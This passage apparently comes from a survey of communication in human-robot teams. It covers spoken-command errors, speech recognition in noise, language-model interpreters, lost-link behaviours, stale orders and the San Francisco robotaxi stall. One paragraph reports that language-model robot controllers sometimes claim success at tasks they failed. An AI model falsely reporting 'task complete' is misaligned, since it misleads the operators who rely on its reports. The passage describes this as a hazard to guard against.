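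Longer messages caused more errors. Clearances with four or more pieces of information made up 26% of the read-backs but 51% of the errors. Findings like this led to the advice that controllers should send shorter messages, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) repeated that advice in a 2009 report. It is also good advice for anyone directing robots by voice. *Architecting Large Action Models for Human-in-the-Loop Intelligent Robots* (2025) reports that a robot arm's speech software correctly handled 97.9% of spoken commands from three people, and that its few errors came in long, multi-step instructions.

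A read-back can also show that the wrong receiver took an order. In one exchange, a controller gave an instruction to flight 203, but the pilot of flight 785, from the same airline, accepted it. Pilots and controllers used different call signs for the same aircraft 79 times, and 53% of those mismatches went uncorrected. A perfect read-back doesn't guarantee the right action either. One pilot repeated a new radio frequency correctly and then dialed in a different one.

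The aviation rates do not transfer directly to robot teams. Pilots and controllers train for this and use standard phrases, while a kayaker in Aquaticus had a short briefing. But a controller has to notice one wrong read-back among a hundred right ones, and someone whose speech software errs every few minutes might listen more carefully, at least until they start saying "yes" out of habit.

Software may be able to help with the listening. In *SCOPE*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a language model the text of instructions and their read-backs, and it corrected 96.63% of the faulty read-backs. The conversations were partly synthetic, and using text left out speech-recognition errors. Working from real recordings is harder. *Towards Proactive Air Traffic Safety with Speech LLMs* (2026) reports scores, on a scale where 1 is perfect, of 0.955 for extracting call signs but only 0.667 for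 commands and 0.674 for values such as altitudes. The paper attributes part of the gap to inconsistent labels in the data. Even so, a monitor that identifies the recipient of an order much more reliably than its content could not yet replace the human listener.

### How recognition breaks down in noise

Speech recognition tends to cope with noise up to a point and then get worse quickly. *The Talking Robot* (2026), a study of robots that communicate by sound, tests OpenAI's Whisper, a widely used speech recognizer, on a synthetic voice. The signal-to-noise ratio compares the power of the speech with that of the noise, and at 0 dB they are equal.

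| Signal-to-noise ratio | Characters wrong |
|---|---|
| No added noise | 0.1% |
| 10 dB | 5.4% |
| 5 dB | 7.6% |
| 0 dB | 35.8% |
| -5 dB | 64.5% |
| -10 dB | 89.2% |

Increasing the noise power about threefold lowers the signal-to-noise ratio from 5 dB to 0 dB and multiplies the errors by almost five. A kayaker opening the throttle could plausibly cross that range in a second or two. A recognizer that worked well at the dock would then fail when the kayaker is in a hurry.

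Other voices are a separate problem, because a robot can mistake a bystander's words for part of a command. *Speech-to-Trajectory* (2025) describes a robot picking up "right" from a bystander while its user says "go forward". The system coped well when the researchers removed a keyword from a command, but its accuracy fell significantly when they cut commands short or mixed in words from someone else. Laboratory tests can easily miss this problem because, as *Human-robot conversation with multiple participants in noisy public spaces* (2026) points out, researchers often test conversational robots where there is little background noise.

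### Language models as interpreters

Many newer systems pass the recognized text to a language model, which works out what the speaker wants, so users largely don't need to memorize a grammar. In *Multimodal-Language-Model-Driven Interaction and Companionship for Service Robots in Elderly-Care Facilities* (2026), a robot with a language model completed 84 of 90 spoken requests, while a keyword system completed 44. Both systems did well on explicit commands. The keyword system failed every time on indirect requests such as "I'm thirsty", where the language model correctly had the robot fetch something.

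Strachan reports in *Team Players* that in early 2026 the US Defense Innovation Unit announced a $100 million prize for software that turns plain language into tasks for several autonomous vehicles. Published tests of such software on robot teams are still limited. For instance, *SwarmChat* (2025) presents a voice and text interface for robot swarms that its developers had tried only with combinations of keywords.

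In the most relevant test, Ameri and colleagues ran 10,000 trials of synthetic spoken commands for a team of drones. They used 14 voices with 11 accents, and played each command both clean and with added noise. Whisper transcribed the speech, and a small language model running on a local computer identified the action and the drone. In one version, the model also had rules for correcting sound-alike errors, such as "drone too" for "drone two".

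| | Noisy, no repair rules | Noisy, with rules | Clean, no repair rules | Clean, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right action | 76.0% | 84.6% | 84.8% | 91.5% |
| Right drone | 51.3% | 70.4% | 57.4% | 75.4% |
| Both right | 42.5% | 62.9% | 50.6% | 70.5% |
| Critical commands executed in error | 41.4% | 15.3% | 32.0% | 7.4% |

The repair rules helped a great deal, but even with clean audio the system got the action or the drone wrong about three times in ten. Removing the noise improved accuracy by less than 8 percentage points. Much of the remaining error came from short words that sound like other common words. The system recognized "altitude" almost perfectly even in noise but did poorly with "zoom", and Whisper once transcribed "Drone four, zoom" as "Drone person". Giving vehicles longer and more distinctive names than "two" and "four" might reduce errors as much as a better microphone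 would.

These rates may not predict what real operators would experience. Some of the synthetic speech was hard even for people to understand, and the researchers deliberately left out the drone's name in 15% of commands and corrupted the action in 5%. Their design also requires an operator to confirm any critical order, such as aborting a mission, but the test had no operators, so it could not measure how many errors confirmation would stop.

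*End-to-End Voice Intent Recognition for Spontaneous Human-Drone Interaction with Naive Users* (Henry, Rossato and colleagues, 2026) used real speech, though for only one drone. In 29 pairs of French students, one student gave directions by voice and the other flew the drone from another room. The researchers then tested software on the recordings. A system that transcribed the speech and interpreted the text got 79% of clear commands right, while one that interpreted the audio directly got 93%. On a wider set that included hesitant and ambiguous speech, the scores fell to 59% and 82%.

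The student pilots in this experiment also got 16.1% of explicit commands wrong, making a different movement from the one their partner had clearly asked for. It would be unfair to expect speech software to obey perfectly when human partners do not, although a human pilot who turns the wrong way can hear the correction and respond at once.

Language models respond too slowly for some spoken commands. Henry and colleagues put the models' response times at 4 to 8 seconds, far too slow for steering a drone by voice, while their own system took 7 milliseconds. A delay of a few seconds matters much less for an order like "search the north bank".

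### Fluent and wrong

When a fixed-grammar recognizer fails, the speaker can often tell, because it produces no result or an obviously odd sentence. A language model can instead produce a sensible order that the speaker did not give. The few errors in the elderly-care trials were of this kind, with ambiguous wording leading to plausible actions that did not fit the robot's procedures. Strachan warns that language models tend to fill gaps with assumptions, which helps when someone says "I'm thirsty" but is dangerous when someone doesn't specify which drone should land.

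Ameri and colleagues found that their model could interpret "halt" or "stop what you are doing" as either "suspend", which makes a drone hover in place, or "abort", which ends the mission and makes the drone return or land. If the operator wanted the drone to wait over a casualty, "abort" would send it away. Repeating the operator's words would not expose the mistake, because the operator would truthfully answer yes to "Did you say halt?" The question has to state the interpretation, as in "End the mission and bring drone two home?"

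Confidence scores help a system decide when to ask the operator for confirmation. In Henry and colleagues' tests, the median confidence was 0.81 for correct interpretations and 0.46 for wrong ones. Their system once interpreted "à gauche" (to the left) as "up" with a confidence of 0.48, so a rule to confirm anything below 0.6 would have caught the error. A higher threshold catches more errors but interrupts the operator more often, and Ameri and colleagues warn that constant questions would make a system unusable.

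Practicing spoken commands gives operators less protection when a language model interprets them than when a fixed grammar does. Identical inputs to a language model may produce different swarm behavior (*Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm*, 2026). Robots can also misunderstand people, interrupt them too early or fail to respond (Cao, Parreira and Stiber, *ERR@HRI 2.0 Challenge*, 2025). An early interruption is especially risky during a command because it can cut off the part that says where or how far to go.

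A robot's spoken reports to its operator can also be wrong. *From Language to Action* (2026) compared the conclusions of language models controlling a simulated robot with the actual state of the simulation, and found that a model could conclude it had succeeded at a task when it had failed. If a robot then announces "task complete", it misleads its operator however clearly it speaks, and reading back the original order will not correct the error.

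A true report can also leave out what the listener needs. In *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery* (2026), people tried to help robots using requests written by language models. Experts succeeded in 73.9% of trials and novices in 57.5%. Requests written by people did not reliably give novices enough information either. The study used written requests, so it did not test the effects of noise or mishearing. An operator who has just returned from another task may know the robot well but, like the novices, lacks the background to the request. If the robot speaks the request, that operator also has only one chance to take it in.

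## What vehicles do without contact and when contact returns

A vehicle that loses its link cannot receive new instructions, so it follows a rule that somebody chose beforehand. That rule affects how soon contact returns and determines how much the operator can work out about the vehicle while it is silent.

### Seven responses to a lost link

| Response | What it assumes | When it fails | What the operator can infer during the silence |
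|---|---|---|---|
| Stop and wait | Staying put is safe and someone else will restore the link | The vehicle has stopped in a dead spot | It is close to its last reported position |
| Continue the last order | The order still makes sense and has an end | The situation changes | Roughly how far along its route it is |
| Return home | The way back is open and the battery will last | A door has closed, or the operator has moved on | Its likely route and arrival time |
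| Go back to where the link last worked | The place caused the loss, not the radio | The radio has broken, or a relay has moved away | It should reappear about as soon as it can drive back |
| Seek a teammate | The teammate is near its last known position | The teammate has left, perhaps to search too | Only the general direction |
| Act as a relay | The vehicle knows where the gap is and its own task can wait | Two vehicles fill the same gap | It is probably between the operator and the vehicle that dropped out |
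| Meet at an agreed place and time | Both clocks agree and both vehicles can get there | One is late or stuck | Little until the meeting, when absence suggests trouble |

How a vehicle should respond to losing contact depends partly on its current order. A joystick command such as "forward at 1 m per second" has no end, so it should lapse within a fraction of a second of losing contact. A boat ordered to search a river bank can safely finish the search alone. The type of vehicle also matters, because an airplane cannot stop and has to circle instead.

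The operator's inferences hold only if the vehicle detects that it has lost contact. If telemetry fails while commands still get through, the vehicle may continue with its order while the operator assumes it is returning home. A heartbeat that covers both directions prevents this.

### Ulam and Arkin's recovery behaviors

In 2004 Ulam and Arkin compared several of these responses in simulation. Their robots crossed models of two military training sites, with 20 missions at each. After losing contact, a robot could retrace its path, head for the last known position of its nearest teammate, move into nearby open space or climb a nearby slope. In the control runs, robots made no attempt to restore contact. These are some of the results for teams of two:

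| What the robots did | Robots that reached their goal | Time steps to restore contact | Area covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recovery attempt | 95% | 140 | 1,491 m² |
| Both sought their teammate | 98% | 69 | 1,452 m² |
| Both retraced their paths | 34% | 80 | 1,193 m² |
| Both moved into open space | 25% | 362 | 4,186 m² |
| Both climbed | 46% | 474 | 1,220 m² |
| One sought its teammate, one stopped | 84% | 77 | 1,394 m² |
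| One retraced its path, one stopped | 13% | 89 | 879 m² |

Seeking a teammate restored contact twice as fast as making no attempt, but it hardly changed how many robots finished, since the difference between 98% and 95% is within the margin of error. Most other responses seriously harmed the mission.

Robots often lost contact because they passed an obstacle on opposite sides. Retracing their paths restored the link, but they often lost it again at the same obstacle when they resumed the mission. Robots that moved toward each other tended to end up on the same side of the obstacle.

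With four robots, Ulam and Arkin also varied who responded. Without any recovery attempt, 79% of robots reached their goals. With one, the figures were:

| Behavior | Whole team responded | Cut-off robot and nearest neighbor responded | Only the cut-off robot responded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrace path | 0% | 3% | 32% |
| Seek teammate | 80% | 75% | 76% |
| Move into open space | 10% | 24% | 79% |
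| Climb | 10% | 14% | 67% |

Letting only the cut-off robot respond usually protected the mission because the others kept working, but it slowed recovery. When robots sought their teammates, contact returned after 138 time steps if only the cut-off robot responded and after 93 if all four did.

Ulam and Arkin then built a sequencer, a program that chooses among the behaviors. It stores which surroundings suit each behavior, so a robot on flat ground does not try to climb. If several behaviors fit, the sequencer picks the one with the best record so far. It also abandons a behavior that has run too long, and chooses again when the surroundings change, for example when a slope comes into view.

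With the sequencer, four-robot teams completed slightly more missions than the control teams, and did best when only the cut-off robot responded. The sequencer helped more when the whole team responded, where fixed behaviors had brought at most 32% of robots to their goals, except when all four sought teammates. It avoided these low rates and restored contact as fast as the best fixed behaviors. The paper is inconsistent about whether recovery was also faster when only the cut-off robot responded.

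Ulam and Arkin tried most of the individual behaviors on two real robots, mainly with a simulated network, and reported similar initial results. The sequencer's results come from simulation alone.

### Planning for silence

In later systems, loss of contact is a normal part of the mission. Cladera and colleagues explain that a team that must stay connected can work only where its network reaches. Robots can travel farther if they arrange meetings in advance or exchange data whenever they happen to come within range. In their scheme, an aerial robot also seeks out ground robots and carries their data. Its messages are small enough to send during brief encounters. After ten minutes of one experiment, the aerial robot's map took up 40 kilobytes, which a 1 Mbps link can carry in about a third of a second.

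Saboia and colleagues, whose robots dropped radios underground, made a robot's return depend on how much unsent data it had. Above 300 kilobytes, the robot stopped exploring and headed for the nearest place on its map with a strong signal, or unexplored ground beside it. It resumed exploring once the backlog fell below 200 kilobytes. The gap between the two thresholds keeps a robot from repeatedly turning around. If the backlog had not shrunk after 60 seconds of waiting, the robot treated this as congestion and moved to a place with a strong signal closer to the base.

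Under this rule, a robot that stores 100 kilobytes a minute turns back after three minutes, while one that stores 20 kilobytes a minute turns back after fifteen minutes. An operator therefore can't tell whether a robot is overdue without knowing how fast it stores data. Saboia and colleagues concluded that long outages are acceptable if robots can reliably decide when to return. Less capable robots need wider radio coverage so that a supervisor can step in.

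Scheduled meetings give the operator firmer expectations. *FlyKites* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) arranges robots in a ring, and each robot schedules meetings only with its two neighbors. At a meeting, the pair merge their maps, divide the unexplored places between them and agree on when and where to meet next. They also check whether someone must report to the operator, who sets the longest permitted gap between visits. If so, one of them becomes the messenger.

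In one simulation, eight robots explored a cave of 65 by 57 m with a 60-second limit between visits. They finished the map after 1,498 seconds, and the operator had all of it 73 seconds later. When a robot needed live help, others stopped exploring and formed a relay chain. Tasks that needed the operator took 304 seconds on average from discovery to completion, compared with 894 when the team postponed them until it had finished exploring. An operator who stayed in one place instead of moving could complete only 60% of the tasks, because the longer chains needed more robots than the team had.

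Tian and colleagues tested a related scheme with four real robots and two operators in an office building. They limited the age of unreported information to 300 seconds, and the longest delays were 287 and 263 seconds. Both delays were close to the limit, so an operator should expect the robots to use most of the allowed time before reporting.

Their robots also use missed meetings to detect failures. In a simulation with three teams, a robot waited 30 seconds for one ring neighbor or 60 seconds for the other before treating it as lost. The remaining robots then closed the ring. After one failure, closing it took three more meetings.

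### A predictable response or a better one

A fixed meeting can waste time if the robots have moved far from the meeting place while exploring. Rossano, Lim and How (2026), in *Communication-Constrained Multi-Robot Exploration With Adaptive Communication Windows*, let each robot decide whether to attend. As a meeting approaches, the robot looks for a route that reaches the meeting place in time and passes useful unexplored spots. If it finds none, it keeps exploring and considers the next meeting instead. After many missed meetings, the robot must attend.

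In simulations with three robots, this method was faster than both fixed meetings and chance encounters on all four maps, cutting exploration time by up to 23%. Its average advantage over chance encounters was only 2 to 3% on a small maze and a tunnel network with bottlenecks, but 9 to 10% on an urban map and a tunnel network with more connections. With fixed meetings, the robots shared more of what they knew for much of the run but explored less in total.

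The simulation had no human operator, and an operator might not welcome the change. Under Tian and colleagues' rule, a robot that misses a meeting is in trouble or at least late, but under Rossano and colleagues' rule it may have skipped the meeting for a more useful task. If meetings come every five minutes and attendance becomes compulsory after six misses, a robot that gets stuck right after a meeting could go unnoticed for more than half an hour.

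Ulam and Arkin's sequencer creates a similar problem because it learns from past attempts. A robot may respond differently to two identical outages, and an operator without access to its history can't predict how it will respond.

A reasonable compromise is to fix the times and places of meetings and let the robots adapt in between. In *BodyGuards* (2026), a scheme for robots that escort people through unknown places, robots with time to spare before a meeting use it to explore. The operator knows where each robot should be at the next meeting, though not where it is until then. Designers can also set a timetable of responses to lost contact, such as holding position for one minute, retracing the route for five and then going home. The operator can then work out what a robot should be doing from the time elapsed, provided the operator and the robot agree on when the outage began.

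None of these experiments measured how well an operator could predict the position of a robot that had lost contact. The case for predictability therefore rests largely on practice in other fields, especially aviation.

### Rules in the air and at sea

When a crewed aircraft on an instrument flight loses its radio, FAA instructions have controllers direct traffic based on what they expect the pilot to do. They can keep other aircraft clear because pilots follow published procedures. The rules for drones apply the same principle to software.

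In the United States, a drone that loses its control link may transmit the code 7400, which appears on the controller's display. Under the FAA's *Section 2. Beacon/ADS-B Systems*, part of its instructions to controllers, the controller then:

1. finds the drone's lost-link procedure in its airworthiness certificate or its certificate of waiver or authorization
2. coordinates as needed so that the drone can carry it out
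3. tells a supervisor, when feasible, so that someone can document the event
4. turns to the emergency rules if the drone departs from the procedure or something else goes wrong.

Under these rules, a drone that took a better route home than the programmed one would count as deviating, and the controller would have to consider an emergency. According to *Lost Link*, on the training site CFI Notebook, a lost-link procedure should at least specify a route, places to circle, altitudes, how people will communicate and where to end the flight if recovery is impossible.

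The FAA notice that introduced the code, *N JO 7110.724 5-2-9 UAS Lost Link* (2016), counted the failure of either link as a lost link. It also warned controllers that some drones would still send 7600, the older code for radio failure.

Even a fixed procedure helps only if the people who need it know it. FAA researchers observed that the paper certificate was not designed to get lost-link information to controllers effectively, so they tried building the drones' contingency routes into published flight procedures.

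Other countries have moved more slowly. The *Proposal on Issuance of a Secondary Surveillance Radar SSR Special Purpose Code* (2020) from CANSO, an association of air traffic service providers, records that an expert panel of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) had agreed on 7400. The United Kingdom has since adopted the code, but ICAO had still not officially recognized it, according to *Squawk 7400 the UK introduces a new code for UAS* from the flight-tracking service Flightradar24. In 2025, the European Union introduced a new code for radio failure in crewed aircraft, but none for drones.

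The FAA sent its final rule on drone flights beyond the pilot's sight to the White House for review on July 10, 2026 (Harrison, 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*). The review was still under way on December 3 (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*).

The 1972 international regulations for preventing collisions at sea have no signal for a lost link. The closest is two red lights, one above the other, for a vessel "not under command", meaning one that cannot keep clear of others because of exceptional circumstances. A robot boat fits that description if it drifts after losing contact, but not if it still avoids traffic by itself. In a 2024 road map, the International Maritime Organization planned a voluntary code for autonomous ships in 2026 and a binding one in force by 2032.

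### Orders that arrive too late

Storing a message until the link returns suits a report that a robot has found a casualty, but it can make an order dangerous.

Suppose at 12:00 an operator orders a ground robot to drive into a storeroom and look for a casualty. The link is down, so the order waits in a queue. At 12:05 a rescuer enters the room on foot and kneels behind the door. When the link returns at 12:10, the robot receives the ten-minute-old order and drives in.

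Canceling the order may not help. A cancellation sent at 12:06 would wait in the same queue, and the robot may already be moving when the cancellation arrives. If the network delivers messages out of sequence, the robot may get the cancellation first, find nothing to cancel and then carry out the original order.

An expiry time prevents the original accident. If the order expires at 12:03, a robot that receives it later discards it. The right lifetime depends on how quickly the situation can change, so an order to enter a room where people are working should expire sooner than an order to map an empty field. The protection also depends on accurate clocks, because a robot whose clock is 30 seconds behind will obey an order for 30 seconds too long.

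Sequence numbers help a robot handle messages that arrive out of order. If a command is number 14 and its cancellation is number 15, a robot that has received 15 rejects 14. It also rejects a second copy of 14, so it doesn't carry out a command such as "move 20 meters forward" twice. But sequence numbers don't help the robot reject a delayed command if the operator never sent a newer message. They also don't show which command is newer when two operators number their commands separately, because one operator's 14 may be older than the other's 9. Each command can instead identify the one it replaces. A robot working on command 12 would then refuse a command that replaces command 11 and tell the sender why.

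Adding a condition to an order helps the robot respond to changes it can't detect from the clock or the numbering. "Enter if the door is open and nobody is inside" is still safe at 12:10 if the robot's sensors can find the rescuer. Someone behind the door may be hard to see, so relying on the condition alone would be unwise.

Some orders should be delayed until the whole team can receive them. While robots are away on separate tasks, Tian and colleagues' software postpones requests to relocate the operator, because those robots might not receive the operator's new location.

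### Reconnecting step by step

Consider again the boat from the opening section, which finished searching the north bank during a four-minute outage and followed a detection south. Suppose its operator meanwhile queued an order to return to the dock, valid for two minutes, and a second operator sent another boat to the north bank. When the link returns, the team can recover in five steps:

1. Exchange current state. The boat sends its position, the order it was following, what it has finished and why it is heading south. This goes ahead of any backlog. The operators' computer sends the orders now in force and the other boat's task.
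2. Discard expired orders. The order to return to the dock has lapsed. The computer deletes it and informs the operator, who might otherwise think the boat is coming back.
3. Look for conflicts and duplicates. The second boat is about to search water that the first has already covered.
4. Agree on one plan. The operators let the first boat follow its find and give the second boat a new area. If they disagree, one of them needs the authority to decide.
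5. Resume. The boat repeats the new plan and starts on it once an operator has confirmed it. Until then, it keeps doing whatever its designers consider safe.

Robots can do part of this without people. When Rossano and colleagues' robots meet, they merge their maps. If one map shows an obstacle where another shows open space, the merged map keeps the obstacle. The robots then drop their claims to unexplored regions and hold an auction. Each robot's bid for a region depends on the travel distance, how much the robot is expected to discover there and how far the region is from other robots' claims. The highest bidder takes its region, and the rest bid again. Claims by absent robots still count, so the group tends to avoid the regions those robots have claimed.

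Each robot also keeps a timestamped record of every teammate's plan and uses the latest version, even if another robot relayed it. This works only if a relayed plan keeps its original timestamp. Suppose robot A tells B at 12:00 that it is going north, then tells C at 12:05 that it is going south. If B relays the old plan to C at 12:09 and C timestamps it 12:09, C will wrongly replace "south" with "north".

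When two robots agree on a new plan, a third that is due to meet one of them can be left waiting. In Tian and colleagues' system, robots in a ring have appointments with their neighbors. Before leaving the ring, a robot meets one neighbor, which works out a new schedule without the departing robot. The departing robot then delivers that schedule to its other neighbor at their existing appointment and leaves. Robots in the same ring that meet by chance exchange data but don't change their appointments.

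When a link keeps dropping, two vehicles can never both be certain that they have agreed, because the last acknowledgement can always get lost. The designer has to choose which mistake is less harmful. If boat A hands a search area to boat B but keeps searching until B accepts, a lost reply means that both boats search it. If A leaves as soon as it sends the handover and that message is lost, neither boat searches the area. Searching an area twice is usually better than missing it, but when two robots need a tunnel with room for only one, it is safer for neither to enter.

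## What communication failure does to team performance

To study communication failure, researchers have slowed the operator's screen, hidden part of a display, dropped some of the robots' messages or added delay to a simulation. They have seldom cut an operator off from a working fleet for several minutes and measured the effect on performance. A larger and less controlled test came in San Francisco in December 2025, when robotaxis across the city needed human help on the same evening.

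### Slow screens and waiting

In *On Multi-Human Multi-Robot Remote Interaction*, Patel, Sonar and Pinciroli (2021) reduced how often screens updated for people directing simulated robots through a web browser. In a pilot study, 20 students, each working alone, had the robots push one large object and two small ones to a goal. Each student did this six times, with gaps between screen updates of 0 to 2.5 seconds, in half-second steps. There was no time limit, so the researchers measured how long the task took.

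A gap of half a second made no significant difference to the time, but gaps of one second or more did. Mental load and frustration rose too. Two people stopped early at the longest gaps, and eleven others said 2.5 seconds was the most they could stand. Some reported slight headaches and tired eyes.

The number of actions people took did not change significantly, but they waited longer between them. Remote operators have long worked this way, giving a command and waiting to see its effect before giving the next. Waiting is sensible, because someone who acts on an old picture may correct an error that the last command has already fixed, but it slows the work. If a task needs 40 actions and the operator waits an extra two seconds after each, it takes 80 seconds longer even without any mistakes.

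In the pilot study, the gaps between pictures lasted 2.5 seconds. Operators knew that another picture was coming and roughly when, and waiting always brought one. The study did not test a complete loss of contact, in which operators don't know how long the silence will last and have to decide when to stop waiting. Its results probably apply best to a weak link that still delivers pictures, and to the first few seconds of an outage, before anyone realizes that the next picture is not just late.

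### When one partner has the better link

In the main study, the same 20 people worked in ten pairs. Each person's screen updated every 0.25 or 2.25 seconds, and each pair tried all four combinations. Communication between partners had no added loss or delay.

Pairs finished fastest when both had fast screens and slowest when both had slow ones. In Patel and colleagues' ranking of the four situations, people took the most actions when they had the fast screen and their partner had the slow one, and the fewest when it was the other way round. This suggests that work shifted to the partner with the faster screen. Four participants preferred two slow screens to an unequal pair because they could then share the work equally.

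However, a direct comparison of partners within the unequal pairs found no difference in how much they did. The test statistic was exactly zero, so the partner with the fast screen was no more often the busier of the two than the less busy. A shift of work is plausible, but this study doesn't establish it.

Operators with the slow screen did report more effort, less spare mental capacity, less trust in the interface and a poorer understanding of what the robots were doing than their partners. The two understood each other's actions about equally well, which Patel and colleagues attribute to the working channel between them. Splitting a fleet equally between two operators may not be fair, because the one with the worse link may be less able to notice when a vehicle needs help.

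In the same paper, seven pairs of people played one round in which they could neither talk nor see each other's commands, though they could still communicate with the robots. They rated their awareness and workload worse than in rounds with speech, a shared display or both. Their task scores did not differ significantly, perhaps because most pairs could finish in the time allowed and improved with practice.

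Cutting partners off from each other also makes conflicting orders more likely. If two operators sent the same robot to different places, the software kept the later order. An operator with a slow screen and no voice channel could easily overwrite their partner's order without knowing it existed. Patel and colleagues did not report how often this happened.

### Late orders and overlapping searches

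Delay harms some tasks much more than others. In *Human-Guided Management of Collaborating Unmanned Vehicles in Degraded Communication Environments*, Southern (2010) ran 3,780 simulated ten-minute missions. In each, one operator and four drones searched for ten moving targets, tracked those they found and destroyed the hostile ones. Southern delayed messages by up to 10 seconds on each link and tried three network layouts. Four drones and a ground station have 20 possible one-way links between them.

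| Layout | Links available | Loss of tracking time with a 10-second delay |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone linked to everyone | 20 | About 4 percentage points |
| Two pairs of drones, each drone also linked to the ground station | 12 | About 4 percentage points |
| One-way ring | 5 | About 15 percentage points |

To keep track of a target, a drone had to revisit it before the target wandered too far. The ground station's computer created a task for the visit, the operator approved it, and the drones agreed among themselves who would go. In the ring, messages passed from drone to drone with a delay at every step, so a message could take 40 seconds to reach the last one. If a drone must revisit a target within 60 seconds, a 40-second delay leaves the drones 20 seconds to agree on who goes and to fly there. The target may be gone by the time a drone can act on an order that was sensible when the operator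 approved it.

Destroying a hostile target took even more steps. The operator had to identify it and approve a plan, a drone had to keep it in view, an armed drone had to reach it, and the operator had to confirm the attack. Averaged over the three layouts, a 10-second delay reduced the share of hostile targets destroyed by at least 15 percentage points.

Delay reduced search performance much less. The area covered fell by about 2 to 4 percentage points once there was some delay, then leveled off as the delay grew. Drones with no other task searched on their own, so they needed few messages. Southern suggests that the small loss occurred because neighboring drones could not exchange positions quickly enough and searched the same ground. Gao and Cummings similarly saw people duplicate work when they missed messages in a chat window.

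Removing eight of the 20 links made no measurable difference, provided that every drone kept a direct link to the ground station. The number of working links is therefore a poor measure of how badly a communication failure has affected a team. Southern suspects that the links to the ground station matter most for tracking, but did not remove them one at a time to test this.

Asking the operator to review the plan more often did not make up for the delay. But the operator in these missions was also simulated, based on how 30 people had used the system with perfect communication. Its decision times did not change with the delay, whereas the students in the pilot study waited longer between actions as their screens slowed. Real operators would probably wait longer too, so Southern's figures may understate how much delay hurts performance, unless people find ways around the delay that the model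 lacks.

### Why a worse link can look safer

In the pairs study, people's trust fell, as it should, when their information got worse, probably because anyone could see the picture jerking. People are more likely to misplace their trust when a failure has no visible sign.

In *Measuring the Effects of Communication Quality on Multi-robot Team Performance*, Zhivkov, Schneider and Sklar sent two robots to six locations in an office building and had a server randomly drop 0, 25, 50 or 75% of the position messages the robots exchanged. They ran each setting 25 times in simulation and 20 times with real robots on a simpler course.

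In simulation, missions took significantly longer with 25% loss than with none, but raising the loss from 25% to 75% made no significant difference. With real robots, only 75% loss slowed missions significantly. Zhivkov and colleagues give charts and significance tests but not average times, so it is hard to say how much slower the missions were.

When two robots came within a set distance of each other, both stopped, and the one closer to its next destination went first. The software counted each encounter as a near collision. The count rose when message loss went from 0 to 25%, but fell at 50 and 75%. Zhivkov and colleagues attribute the fall to missing position messages. A robot that doesn't know where its teammate is can't tell that the two are close, so it doesn't stop and the encounter isn't counted. The count also left out any contact that the robots' bumpers detected. Someone looking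 only at this count could conclude that losing 75% of messages was safer than losing 25%.

Warnings on an operator's display can mislead in the same way, because a vehicle that has lost its connection can't send any. Any measure of safety that depends on the failing channel has this weakness. A bumper that records contacts on the robot itself keeps working during an outage, although the operator may have to wait for the robot to return before reading the record.

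A team can score well despite poor shared understanding, even when the channel works. In *Exploration of the Impact of Interpersonal Communication and Coordination Dynamics*, Demir, Cohen and colleagues had 60 people each work with a "robot" to search a simulated collapsed building for victims. The robot was really a researcher following a script. Pairs that kept returning to the same pattern of messages tended to perform better, but their shared awareness of the situation was no better. The experiment did not test a communication failure, but a team like this could have an excellent record when an outage begins and little shared understanding to fall back on.

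### What the best teams tell each other

When one person's source of information fails, a teammate may still have the information. The teammate can push it (give it unasked), or the person can pull it by asking. An experiment with 22 teams recruited around Arizona State University measured both.

Each team had two participants, a navigator and a photographer, who used text chat to work with a pilot they believed was an AI but who was actually an experimenter following a script. Over ten 40-minute missions, the team flew a simulated drone past a series of targets and photographed them. From the second mission on, the researchers introduced two failures per mission. In one, the photographer or the pilot lost display readings such as altitude and airspeed. In the other, the pilot made an error, such as asking the same question repeatedly, leaving before the photographer had finished or setting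 the altitude for the wrong target.

The researchers sorted the teams into three groups by performance and counted the messages of each kind per minute:

| | No failure | Display failure | Pilot failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing, best 8 teams | 1.18 | 1.59 | 2.04 |
| Pushing, middle 7 | 1.12 | 1.43 | 1.57 |
| Pushing, weakest 7 | 0.94 | 1.42 | 1.50 |
| Pulling, best 8 teams | 0.81 | 1.22 | 1.63 |
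| Pulling, middle 7 | 0.68 | 1.04 | 1.26 |
| Pulling, weakest 7 | 0.85 | 1.35 | 1.39 |

The best teams pushed 28% more information when the pilot failed than when a display did, while the weakest teams responded to both kinds of failure at about the same rate. The best teams' response makes sense because a missing altitude reading needs only one answer. If the pilot has misunderstood something, its teammates have to work out what it got wrong, correct it and check that the correction worked.

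The best teams asked more questions as failures got harder, although the researchers had expected good teams to ask fewer to save time. The total number of chat messages did not differ significantly between the groups, so a supervisor could not have told them apart by message volume alone.

These figures do not prove that pushing information makes a team better, because the groups were based partly on how many failures a team had overcome, and overcoming one required somebody to pass on the right information. Some of the pulling may also come from the script, since the researchers counted the pilot's messages too, and a pilot that repeats a question adds to the total. Practice seems to have helped, since teams pushed more as the missions went on, apart from a dip after a break of one to two weeks.

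The chat kept working throughout the experiment, so the results concern failed displays and misunderstandings, not failed radios. They apply most directly to an operator who loses a screen but can still talk to someone who has the information. When messages go missing, pushing information has another advantage, because only one message has to arrive. Over a link that loses 30% of messages at random, an unrequested report gets through 70% of the time, while a question and its answer both get through only 49% of the time. The drawback of pushing is that the sender has to guess what the other person needs.

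### San Francisco's stalled robotaxis

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to roughly 30% of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo operated about 1,000 driverless taxis in the city. The company explained in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go and wait until somebody answers.

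The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But the power cut caused a spike in requests for confirmation, and the backlog left some cars waiting in traffic. Waymo eventually suspended the service and directed the cars to pull over. The disruption lasted overnight and into the next day, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

The best public account of the damage comes from a March 2026 hearing of the city's supervisors. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, reports that stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. SFCTA also reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis. The company counted only 829 of its vehicles operating in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., so SFCTA's figure may be a count of stops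 instead of cars, or it may be wrong.

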